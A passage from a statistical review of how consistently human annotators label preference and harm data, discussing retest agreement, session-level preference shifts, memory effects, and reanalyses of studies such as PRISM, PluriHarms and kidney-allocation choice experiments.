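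### Reversals that point the same way

Choice noise produces reversals in both directions. Suppose Ines labels 20 pairs on Monday, each with a short answer and a longer, more detailed one, and labels the same pairs again on Thursday. If her probability of choosing the short answer is 0.80 on both days, we would expect about 6.4 reversals, half from short to long and half from long to short. If that probability fell to 0.40 on Thursday, we would expect 9.6 reversals from short to long and only 1.6 from long to short.

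Comparing the directions of reversals doesn't require knowing p. If z is constant, each reversal is equally likely to go either way, whether the pair was easy or hard, so the probability that six independent reversals all go in the same direction is 1 in 32.

This method is also much more sensitive than comparing agreement rates. If two sessions have shifts of +1 and −1, as before, about 30 repeated pairs would be enough to detect the difference. It needs fewer pairs because it uses more information. The researcher has to know which quality the shift affects and which response in each pair has more of it. The method can't detect a shift that is the same in both sessions, however many pairs they share.

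When researchers don't know what might have changed, they can use Birnbaum's other test, which looks for clusters of reversals. If p is constant, the number of reversals between two rounds varies only by chance from one pair of rounds to the next. If someone switches between two sets of preferences, rounds answered under different sets differ on many more problems than rounds answered under the same set. The test therefore compares the variance of these counts with the variance after shuffling. It was significant for four of the 18 people, and eight had a significant result on at least one of the two tests. Birnbaum points out that the test can't detect a switch between sets of preferences that differ on only one problem, because the reversals don't cluster.

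### Weights that fit their own session best

Researchers can also fit a separate set of weights to each session. If Ines's z is constant, weights fitted to her Monday labels should predict her Thursday labels as well as they predict held-back Monday labels. If she had a session state on Monday, those weights should predict the held-back Monday labels better. The comparison needs held-back labels because any model fits its training labels better than new ones.

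Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers fitted a logistic model, the same form as Bradley–Terry, to each person's 60 choices from a session. They then measured how often a person's models from two sessions made the same prediction, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

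Sampling error makes such comparisons unreliable. Even if all 60 choices depended on a single reward difference of 1.4, the estimate from one session would have a standard error of about 0.32, and two sessions' estimates would typically differ by about 0.46. The patients in Keswani and colleagues' study varied on eight features, so the 60 choices had to determine eight weights, each less precisely than they would a single difference. Two models fitted to the same person would therefore disagree on some pairs even if the person's preferences hadn't changed.

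One solution is to split each session's labels in half, fit a model to each half, and measure how much the two models disagree. This is the baseline for disagreement between models fitted to equally small samples from different sessions. The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of a changed preference than the level of agreement, because sampling error should be about the same for sessions two days apart and sessions eight days apart.

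### Trait, occasion and error

Latent state–trait theory puts these comparisons on one scale by dividing a score into a stable trait, a state residual and error. *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures*, by Bader, Columbus and colleagues, defines a latent state as the expected value of a measure for a particular person in a particular situation. If we score a label as 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, its expected value is the probability of picking the short answer, so Ines's latent state in session s is pₛ. Her trait is the average p̄, the state residual is pₛ − p̄, and the error is her actual label minus pₛ.

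The variances add up in the same way:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = V + \mathbb{E}\big[p_s(1-p_s)\big]$$

With shifts of +1 and −1, the total variance of Ines's label on one pair is 0.184. The session accounts for 0.025 of it, or 14%, and choice noise for the other 86%. A second annotator, Tomas, has preferences that are the reverse of hers but vary just as much. Across both annotators, lasting differences between them account for 27% of the variance, the session for 10% and choice noise for 63%.

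A session state that adds little variance to a single label can account for most of the variance in an average. If Ines labels ten similar pairs in one session and a researcher averages her answers, the variance from noise falls from 0.158 to 0.016, but the variance from her session state stays at 0.025, now the larger of the two.

*A Theory of States and Traits—Revised* (Steyer, Mayer and colleagues, 2015) bases its revised theory on a person at a particular time, so Ines can have one trait when she starts a labelling job and another six months later. A study that covers only one week would treat her trait as constant and could not detect the change.

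Applying the theory directly to labels has a drawback because, on the probability scale, the amount of noise depends on p, and the same change in z has a large effect on a close call and almost none on an easy pair. It is often better to split the weights themselves and let the choice rule add the noise, as Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020) do for choice data in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*. They note that standard practice in their field is also to hold each person's tastes constant across all their choices.

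### Other causes of the same patterns

If annotators give the same answer to a repeated item more often within a session than between sessions, either the chance of a given answer varies between sessions or something else makes answers within a session more alike. Neither has to involve a change in preferences.

An annotator who remembers an earlier answer may simply repeat it. This is most likely within a session, so it raises agreement there, just as a session state would. If Ines's p were constant at 0.80, answering 16% of within-session repeats from memory would be enough to produce the whole five-point gap.

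Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty per cent could, but many would have got it right without remembering, and Schwarz et al. estimated the part due to memory at 17%. That part did not shrink over the longer intervals in their survey, and a distracting task between the two questions made no difference. They also describe an earlier study in which memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on a similar subject, but only after 80 minutes if they were not. An hour of comparing chatbot answers is full of similar questions, which should make earlier answers harder to remember, but annotators may still remember a striking pair.

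*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid the previous answer, but annotators can still remember an answer they no longer see. Keswani and colleagues went further and shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared. Annotators can also remember answers between sessions. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, studied whether people recall their answers from a previous wave of a survey, which most earlier work had not examined. If annotators recall theirs, their answers will agree too often across sessions and hide real changes in preference.

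The usual advice for retests is to wait long enough for people to forget their earlier answers but not so long that their preferences change. A study of preference change has to allow time for that change, so it needs to retest at several different intervals.

**Practice and attention.** Annotators may become more consistent as they learn the task, or less consistent when they are tired. Birnbaum and Wan treat "replications" within a session as interchangeable and distinguish them from "repetitions" in later sessions, where the person may have learned something in between. Suppose Ines answers carefully in half of her sessions, with p = 0.80, and at random in the other half. Her preferences never change, but her answers agree 4.5 percentage points more often within sessions than across them, almost as large a gap as the shifts of +1 and −1 produced.

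The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish a changed preference from a change in noise on a single pair. If the probability that Ines picks the short answer rises from 0.80 to 0.90, she may prefer short answers more strongly or she may be making fewer mistakes, and the fitted reward difference grows from 1.4 to 2.2 in either case. To tell them apart, researchers can have her relabel some pairs where she usually picks the short answer and others where she usually picks the long one. Carelessness moves her choice rates on both kinds of pair towards 50%, and practice moves them away from it. If she gives brevity less weight, she picks the long answer more often on both kinds.

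Attention checks also help. Keswani and colleagues excluded sessions in which a participant failed one. But inattention doesn't explain all inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent ratings even from annotators who passed such checks. To check for warm-up effects, researchers can repeat the analysis without the early labels. Cha and colleagues did this with the gambling data, dropping each person's first four answers to every problem.

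Some annotators favour whichever response is on the left. If this adds 1 to the reward difference when the short answer is on the left and subtracts 1 when it is on the right, the probabilities of choosing the short answer are again 0.917 and 0.599. If the software picks a side for each pair at the start of a session and keeps it for the whole session, agreement will be 68.3% within sessions and 63.3% across them, the same as if Ines had session states. Picking the side afresh at every presentation removes this gap.

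A researcher can also show the same pair again with the sides swapped. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some of the pairs in reverse order, and their ratings stayed highly consistent. A habit of choosing one side can't produce agreement after a swap. Low agreement could come from position, noise or a change of preference, so the design also needs repeats in the original order.

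If the guidelines change between Monday and Thursday so that annotators must penalise padding, Ines's reversals will all favour short answers and will persist in later sessions. This looks just like drift, although only the question has changed. Annotators can also interpret the same wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. An annotator who moves from one reading to the other will appear to have changed preferences. Someone who keeps to one reading will have high retest agreement, so consistency checks can't show whether it is the reading the researchers intended. Researchers should keep the instructions fixed throughout the study, or at least record when they change and compare only sessions that used the same version. They can also detect a change of reading by asking annotators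 how they understand the criteria.

Even a well-controlled design shows only that choices changed, not why. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired and making less effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Both explanations fit the same choices, and the researchers conclude that studies also need to collect people's reasons.

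## How often do annotators reverse a label on the same item?

Researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. More than half of those were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough detail to work out the time between labels, and in most of the rest, annotators relabelled the items within one session. The reason given for collecting repeat labels, if any, was usually quality control, and none of the papers suggested that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative in itself. The evidence on reversals therefore comes from a few small retests and from items repeated by accident in larger datasets.

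### Chatbot answers judged again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the retest closest to ordinary reward-model labelling, in which ten people repeated comparisons after three days. In each comparison, they chose between two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with stored facts about them and one without, and rated the better answer "much" or "slightly" better. These ratings let the researchers split the 75 repeated comparisons by strength of preference.

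| Original judgement | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement | Constant p that would give this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a p of 0.85 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.7, and a p of 0.71 to a difference of 0.9. If we take these figures at face value, the reward difference for "much better" is about twice that for "slightly better".

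The rates are imprecise because there are only 75 comparisons. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement would be 57% to 79%, and p could be from 0.69 to 0.88. But they come from only ten people, some of whom may be more consistent than others. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.1 between comparisons by the same person, the interval for overall agreement widens to 54% to 82%. The difference of 15 percentage points between the "much" and "slightly" groups could be due to chance, since its interval is roughly −7 to +37 even without allowing for clustering.

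Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals either. Participants could answer "about the same" on the retest, and the researchers counted a pair as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response again. If many were ties, the values of p in the table are too low.

The researchers also compare the 73.9% retest agreement with the accuracy of their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of choices on the "much better" pairs. Retest agreement isn't an upper limit on accuracy, so the model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests. If an annotator has an 85% chance of giving the likelier answer on every pair, a model that always predicts that answer is right 85% of the time. The annotator's own two answers match less often because both contain noise. The limit would be as low as 73.9% only if annotators were certain about some pairs and completely indifferent about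 the others.

### Language labels repeated after two weeks

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest. Annotators judged whether texts were offensive, whether their sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a phrase referred to something (anaphora). Each task had 50 items, chosen because the original annotators had often disagreed about them. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

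| Task | Possible labels | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found nearly the same rate of agreement, 74.5%, for hate-speech labels over a similar interval. Agreement was no lower when the language changed between English and German, though they had expected it to be, because people tend to find offensive phrases weaker in a second language.

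On the anaphora items, annotators changed about a fifth of their answers, though whether a phrase refers to something is hardly a matter of taste. Reversals at that rate can therefore occur without any change in preference, at least on difficult items like these. Annotators would probably reverse fewer labels on a routine sample.

The two columns of percentages also give a rough idea of how much annotators differ from one another in a lasting way. Using the same calculation as for sessions, but with people in their place, the gap between the columns is twice the variance of p between people. For offensive language, the gap is 6.1 percentage points. Different annotators disagree 31.7% of the time, so lasting differences account for about 6.1/31.7, or 19%, of the variation in labels on a typical item. This suggests that annotators have something like a usual value, m, that persists for at least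 two weeks, although memory of earlier answers could inflate the estimate. But the figure for anaphora is almost the same, at 18%, so the lasting part of z may include habits of reading the instructions as well as preferences.

The annotators were also about equally consistent. Their individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

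Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement together to explain why labels vary. Their scheme treats an item as subjective if people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and as ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own answers. To check this, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.02 for anaphora, and the highest was 0.47, for entailment. Their final classifications did not explain the agreement rates either. The scheme also has no separate category for a change in one person's preference. If Ines came to like longer answers while her colleagues stayed divided, the affected items would look ambiguous.

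### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people chatted with language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), US annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

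Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs that the same annotator had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of an annotator's score differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

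These percentages are not reversal rates on the same item. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator gave different scores to different answers, which is what the task requires.

The two prompts in a PluriHarms pair are never identical. The 673 observations come from about 100 people rating seven pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt higher, as expected, in about 106 of the large differences.

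The three remaining pairs, which make the same request in different words, are a better test. In 16.7% of 281 observations, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The average rating for that pair also fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so part of the difference came from wording that affected annotators in a similar way. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, the ratings differed by that much in only 5% of observations.

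### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean difference of 35. The researchers sorted these pairs into four categories and suggested how engineers should handle each.

| Category | Cases | Mean difference | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | a reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | exclude or give less weight |
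| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | a response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | a reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | use for training |

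Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories largely by content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in the first category because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about such content. They describe the sorting as interpretive and point out that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases don't show how common any category is.

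They treat the cases as a test of consistency over time, which is doubtful because most participants probably finished the whole PRISM task in one sitting. Kirk and colleagues report that the task, a survey followed by about six conversations, took 70 minutes on average. Some of the repeated responses may even have been on the screen together. After the opening turn, participants saw two responses at a time, both from the model they had scored highest, and two samples from one model can be identical. Several of the examples, such as a reply to "Thank you", come from these later turns.

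Kirk and colleagues ran their own check for duplicates and, by coincidence, also found 44. Nearly all arose because two models gave the same answer to one prompt. People were usually consistent when they rated the same text twice at the same moment, with a median difference of 1 point between the two scores and a mean difference of 5.8.

The slider may explain some of the exceptions. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, the slider's starting position. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of 50. A participant who moved one slider to 100 and ignored the identical response beside it would produce a 50-point difference without changing their opinion.

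Scores can also depend on the other responses in view. An average answer may score higher beside three poor ones than beside three excellent ones. In PRISM, both responses came from the participant's favourite model after the opening turn, and average scores rose while the range between responses narrowed. The earlier conversation matters too, since the same reply can be apt in one discussion and evasive in another.

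Reward models trained on comparisons avoid part of this problem. If Ines scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Thursday, both scores have fallen, but she still prefers the first response. A changed score is therefore weaker evidence that z has changed than a reversed choice between the same two responses.

### Why the typical annotator looks worse than the average pair

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, even though only 19.9% of all pairs were inconsistent. The two figures more likely come from different sets of pairs, though a few people with many consistent pairs could also cause such a gap. An appendix to the paper lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same 0.9 threshold, not 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. It also includes a figure from an earlier draft, that only 26.6%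 of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the smaller set, the median annotator in it had no inconsistent pairs.

The larger set may consist mostly of comparisons that aren't repeats. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of responses that competed to answer the same opening prompt, which is close to the 43,933 pairs in the larger set. If these are largely the same pairs, the 56.4% mainly reflects people scoring a good answer higher than a poor one. It can't be used as a reversal rate unless further analysis rules this out.

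### Effects on harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency to test whether it affects a dataset's final labels. They calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings of at least five PluriHarms prompts on one theme, such as self-harm. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from that person's ratings. Annotators with a ratio below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65.

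This ratio doesn't use repeated items. Suppose Ines rates five prompts about self-harm 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because they range from mild to severe, and would give the same ratings a month later. Her retest agreement would be perfect, but her ratio may be high. Someone who rates every prompt on the theme 100 has a ratio of zero and a high average rating. The way the ratio is calculated could therefore create part of its link with strictness.

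Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the high-ratio annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation in their appendix, which drew five annotators at a time, 17 prompts flipped when only the low-ratio half voted and 11 when only the high-ratio half did. The percentage would match the 17 flips if there were about 91 prompts, or all 28 if there were about 150. Prompts with average ratings near the midpoint can flip whenever the group of annotators changes, so the result needs a comparison with halves chosen at random. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the excluded people had unstable preferences.

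One objection to the paper is that the inconsistent annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some of them passed attention checks, that inconsistency also occurred among people who rated clear-cut items consistently, and that it varied with wording and content. This is good evidence against general carelessness, but someone can pass every check and still leave one slider untouched. Screening people by traits such as age, education or politics wouldn't help much either, since these explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

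Another objection is that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator or item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that engineers could build such models, but argue that the categories would still need different treatment, because an engineer should discard a non-attitude and repair the task that produced an artefact. They add that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive ratings, whereas the noise in standard models has no direction. The argument about treatment is stronger, because the evidence for a permissive lean comes from the variance ratio rather than from repeated labels.

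### What a retest can reveal about z

The retests show that a single label does not reliably predict what the same person would choose next time. When annotators returned after days or weeks, they changed between a quarter and a third of their labels, though many of the items were close calls or contentious. The overall agreement rates are all above 50%, so choice noise alone could explain them.

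A retest in a later session, however large, cannot detect session states on its own, because its agreement rate must be compared with the rate for repeats within a session. The three-day and two-week retests have no reported rate for such repeats, and most of the accidental repeats in PRISM probably occurred within a single session.

If an annotator's preferences drift, their agreement with their own earlier labels should fall as the gap between labels grows. In their review, Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the gap, and consistency fell with time in both. In one, annotators repeated ratings after a few minutes to a few days. In the other, they matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and repeated this after one week, two weeks or a month. Word matching leaves little room for personal taste, so the decline there more likely came from annotators forgetting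 their earlier answers or applying the guidelines differently, and the same could be true of the ratings.

The chatbot data could support a more sensitive test. Each pair contained a personalised answer and an impersonal one, so the researchers could check whether the reversals were mostly towards the personalised answer or away from it. There were at most 24 reversals among ten people, so the test would detect only a shift that most of them shared.

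New projects could collect better evidence at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, in different sessions where possible. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats can help identify an annotator who answers at random, but the standard error of that annotator's agreement rate is still about 10 percentage points. To learn about z, a project should split the repeats evenly between the same session and a later one. In the 500-repeat example, this gives 250 of each kind, which is enough to detect session shifts of ±2 but not ±1 for pairs with a usual reward difference of 1.4.

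## Do an annotator's weights change from one session to the next?

A retest compares single answers. To tell whether the weights behind those answers change, researchers need many choices from the same person in each of several sessions. The most detailed data of this kind come from people choosing between kidney patients rather than chatbot answers.

### Repeated choices between patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these studies, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked small groups of people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions at later times. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answer about 10–18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it.

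Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with more people. They recruited 1,410 participants, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and all five spanned just over eight days.

Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time spent on the waiting list. The software generated most pairs at random, but six pairs appeared twice in every session. In one of these, patient A was obese, had no children, did not drink and had no criminal record. Patient B was of normal weight, had three children, drank one drink a day and had two convictions for serious crimes. The other four features were the same for both patients.

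For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often a participant chose the patient they picked less often overall. This share, which they call response instability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the pair, and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs.

These percentages measure something different from the reversal rates in retests, which look higher. A person who makes the less usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two presentations 32% of the time, and a person who makes it 6% of the time will do so 11% of the time. Over six presentations, someone who answers at random would score 34% on average, well below 50%, because six coin flips usually give more of one side than the other. If Ines's probability of choosing one option stayed at 0.80 throughout, she would score about 19% over six presentations. Choice noise alone could therefore explain even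 the least stable pairs.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was higher when a participant found the pair difficult, used many features or took longer to answer. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients' estimated rewards were. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same link with difficulty when z is constant, since people reverse close calls more often than easy ones. The link is therefore not evidence that anyone's weights changed, though it is evidence that the choices weren't careless, since careless answers would be equally unstable on every pair.

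### The missing comparison

Each pair appeared twice per session, so this study, unlike the chatbot retests, has repeats both within a session and across sessions. Keswani and colleagues combined all the presentations into one score and did not report the within-session and across-session rates separately. Their data are public, so other researchers could calculate both rates.

The 404 participants completed about 1,660 sessions with six within-session repeats each, or nearly 10,000 repeats in total. That is about seven times the 1,400 independent repeats needed to detect session shifts of ±1 when the usual reward difference is 1.4. More than 1,400 are needed here because the repeats come from the same people answering the same six pairs, but a shift of that size should probably still be detectable.

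Political surveys give a rough idea of what to expect. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that for at least 75 years, about a quarter of respondents have given a different answer when asked the same question twice. Earlier researchers usually waited months before asking again. In a presentation of the same work, King and Jenke (2026) describe repeating a question within a single survey, with other questions in between. Many of their questions, like the kidney task, described two candidates by a list of features. About a quarter of the answers still changed.

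A constant p of 0.85 would give this rate. If people reverse their answers as often after a few minutes as after several months, changes in preference between sessions can't be adding many reversals. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people answer, and say this randomness barely falls when respondents know their own preferences and the questions are well designed. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the older surveys asked different questions of different people. The kidney data would allow the same comparison with one set of people and pairs.

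### Fitting weights to each session

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. The logistic model that they fitted to each person's 60 choices from a session has the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_{F=1}^{8} \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

where A with subscript F is patient A's value on feature F, and β is the participant's weight on that feature. The eight weights play the role of z.

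To compare two sessions, the researchers generated 10,000 random pairs of patients and had both models predict the participant's choice for each. If the models agree on a share p_obs of the pairs, and would agree on a share p_exp by chance, the score is

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Suppose the models for Monday and Thursday agree on 85% of pairs, and each picks patient A half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the score is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

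Sampling error lowers this score even when the weights are constant. The table shows roughly how much, using the standard large-sample approximation for a person with constant weights on eight evenly spread features. The first column is the standard deviation of the reward difference over random pairs, which is larger for people who choose more consistently.

| Spread of reward differences | Choices that someone who knew the true weights would mispredict | Agreement between two sessions' models | Model stability score |
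|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 13% | 88% | 0.75 |

With only 60 choices per session, actual agreement would be somewhat lower, so a score of 0.6 would not be unusual for someone whose weights never changed. The score also depends heavily on how noisy the person's choices are. Keswani and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between participants' response stability and their model stability. Noise alone would produce a positive correlation, because it makes people's repeated answers less consistent and their fitted weights less precise.

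The decline in model stability with longer gaps between sessions is more useful, because sampling error can't easily explain it. The rank correlation of −0.12 is also unlikely to be due to chance. The 2,700 or so pairs of sessions aren't independent when they come from the same person, but even with only 404 independent observations, one for each person, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.016.

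However, the squared correlation suggests that elapsed time explains only about 1.4% of the variation in the scores. The trend could also arise without any change in weights. People who took longer breaks between sessions may have been less careful throughout, or participants may have become careless in the later sessions, which are part of every long gap. Comparing each person's short gaps with their own long gaps would address the first problem, and comparing pairs of sessions that include the same late session could address the second.

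### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues suspected that people change in different ways. They sorted participants into four groups by splitting them near the middle on response stability and again on model stability. They then used entropy to measure how evenly each participant's choices drew on the eight features. Entropy is low when one feature dominates and high when many matter equally.

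| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Entropy over the sessions | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | starts low and falls (r = −0.23) | growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | starts higher and falls (r = −0.19) | the same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | stays high (r = −0.08, not significant) | many features in use, with little change in their weights |
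| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | highest, and stays high | large changes in the weights, or random answers |

"Stable" here means only more stable than the typical participant. The model stability total sums one score for each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone with five sessions has four scores and someone with three has only two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, people with fewer sessions were more likely to count as unstable.

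The falling entropy in the first two groups looks like a real change, but it has at least three possible causes. Keswani and colleagues discuss two, tiredness and a clearer sense of what matters. At the end, they also asked people who had completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to report using more features than their choices reflected. This fits tiredness if they still cared about features they had stopped checking, but people are also often wrong about how they decide. The researchers asked only once, so these reports can't show whether anyone's reasons changed.

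The third possibility is that the participants became more consistent. If someone uses only one feature, sampling error will still give the other seven small weights, which the entropy calculation includes as if they were real. By the same approximation as before, the one feature they use would appear to have about 52% of the total importance when the spread of reward differences is 2, and 63% when it is 4. A person who became more consistent would therefore seem to be narrowing down to one feature, even though they had used only that feature from the start.

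The evidence for changing weights in the last group is weaker still. Keswani and colleagues report that these participants greatly changed the importance of different features over time (r = 0.74). Their measure is a running total of the squared changes between consecutive sessions. Because squares are never negative, the total can only rise, even if every change is a sampling error, and it will rise fastest for people who answer most randomly. A better test would compare the feature importances from the first session with those from the second and with those from the fifth. Sampling error should add about the same distance to both comparisons, whereas drift would make the fifth session differ more from the first than the second does.

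Keswani and colleagues say that this group may simply answer more randomly. Its members responded faster than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, which suggests they deliberated less.

### Predicting choices from earlier sessions

The researchers then tested how well three kinds of model predicted the participants' choices. They trained the first, a small neural network with a Bradley–Terry choice rule, separately for each person on 80% of that person's data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. A standard neural network trained on each person's choices gave similar results. They trained the third model, an early language model called GPT-2, on half of everyone's choices together. It made more errors than the other two for every group, but the gap between the least and most stable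 groups was only 0.05.

The gap of 0.16 is weak evidence that weights change, because noisy people are hard to predict even when their weights are constant. In the table of constant weights, the noisiest chooser has an unavoidable error rate of 33% and the most consistent one 13%, a larger difference than the study found. People with unstable answers are in the last group by definition, so we should expect higher error there.

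In a second, more direct test, Keswani and colleagues trained each person's Bradley–Terry network on one session and measured its errors on later sessions, in batches of ten consecutive choices. If the weights drift, errors should grow with distance from the training session. In the least stable group, errors grew significantly for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the increase for the second session fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

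The appendix gives a regression of the error rate on the logarithm of the number of choices since training. If we assume this is the natural logarithm, we can calculate the predicted error at the tenth choice after training and at the last one.

| Network trained on | Later choices | Most stable group | Least stable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 240 | 15% to 17% | 27% to 31% |
| Session 2 | 180 | 13% to 16% | 27% to 28% |
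| Session 3 | 120 | 14% to 15% | 26% to 29% |
| Session 4 | 60 | 14% to 14% | 25% to 29% |

Errors in the least stable group rose by one to four percentage points, much less than the difference that already existed between the groups. Errors in the most stable group also rose slightly, and for networks trained on the second session, they rose more than in the least stable group. If this is drift, it isn't limited to people whose answers seem unstable.

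The significance tests probably overstate how certain these trends are. The regression for the first session has 28,219 observations, but the participants' later choices would fill only about 7,500 separate batches of ten, which suggests that the batches overlap and share many answers. The most distant choices also come only from people who completed all five sessions, so the mix of participants changes as the distance grows.

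Growing carelessness could produce the same trend, because later answers would be harder to predict from any session's weights. Researchers could check this by training on the fifth session and predicting the earlier ones. Errors should again rise with distance from the training session if the weights drift, but fall if participants only became more careless, because the earliest answers would be the most predictable.

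### Scientists who judged the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied a different kind of judgement over longer gaps in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys. An AI system had generated six of the ideas, and the seventh, a control, came from a published paper in the participant's field. The control was the same both times, but participants did not know an idea would be repeated. The median gap between surveys was 23 days, and half of the gaps were between 9 and 35 days.

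Participants rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The average overall score for the control rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121). The rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and the p-value from 0.036 to 0.226, depending on how the researchers handled outliers. Despite its title, the study therefore doesn't establish that scores moved in one direction.

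Individual scores did vary a lot. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when people repeat their scores exactly, was 0.59, and the standard deviation of the change was about 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before we could be confident that the change was more than measurement error.

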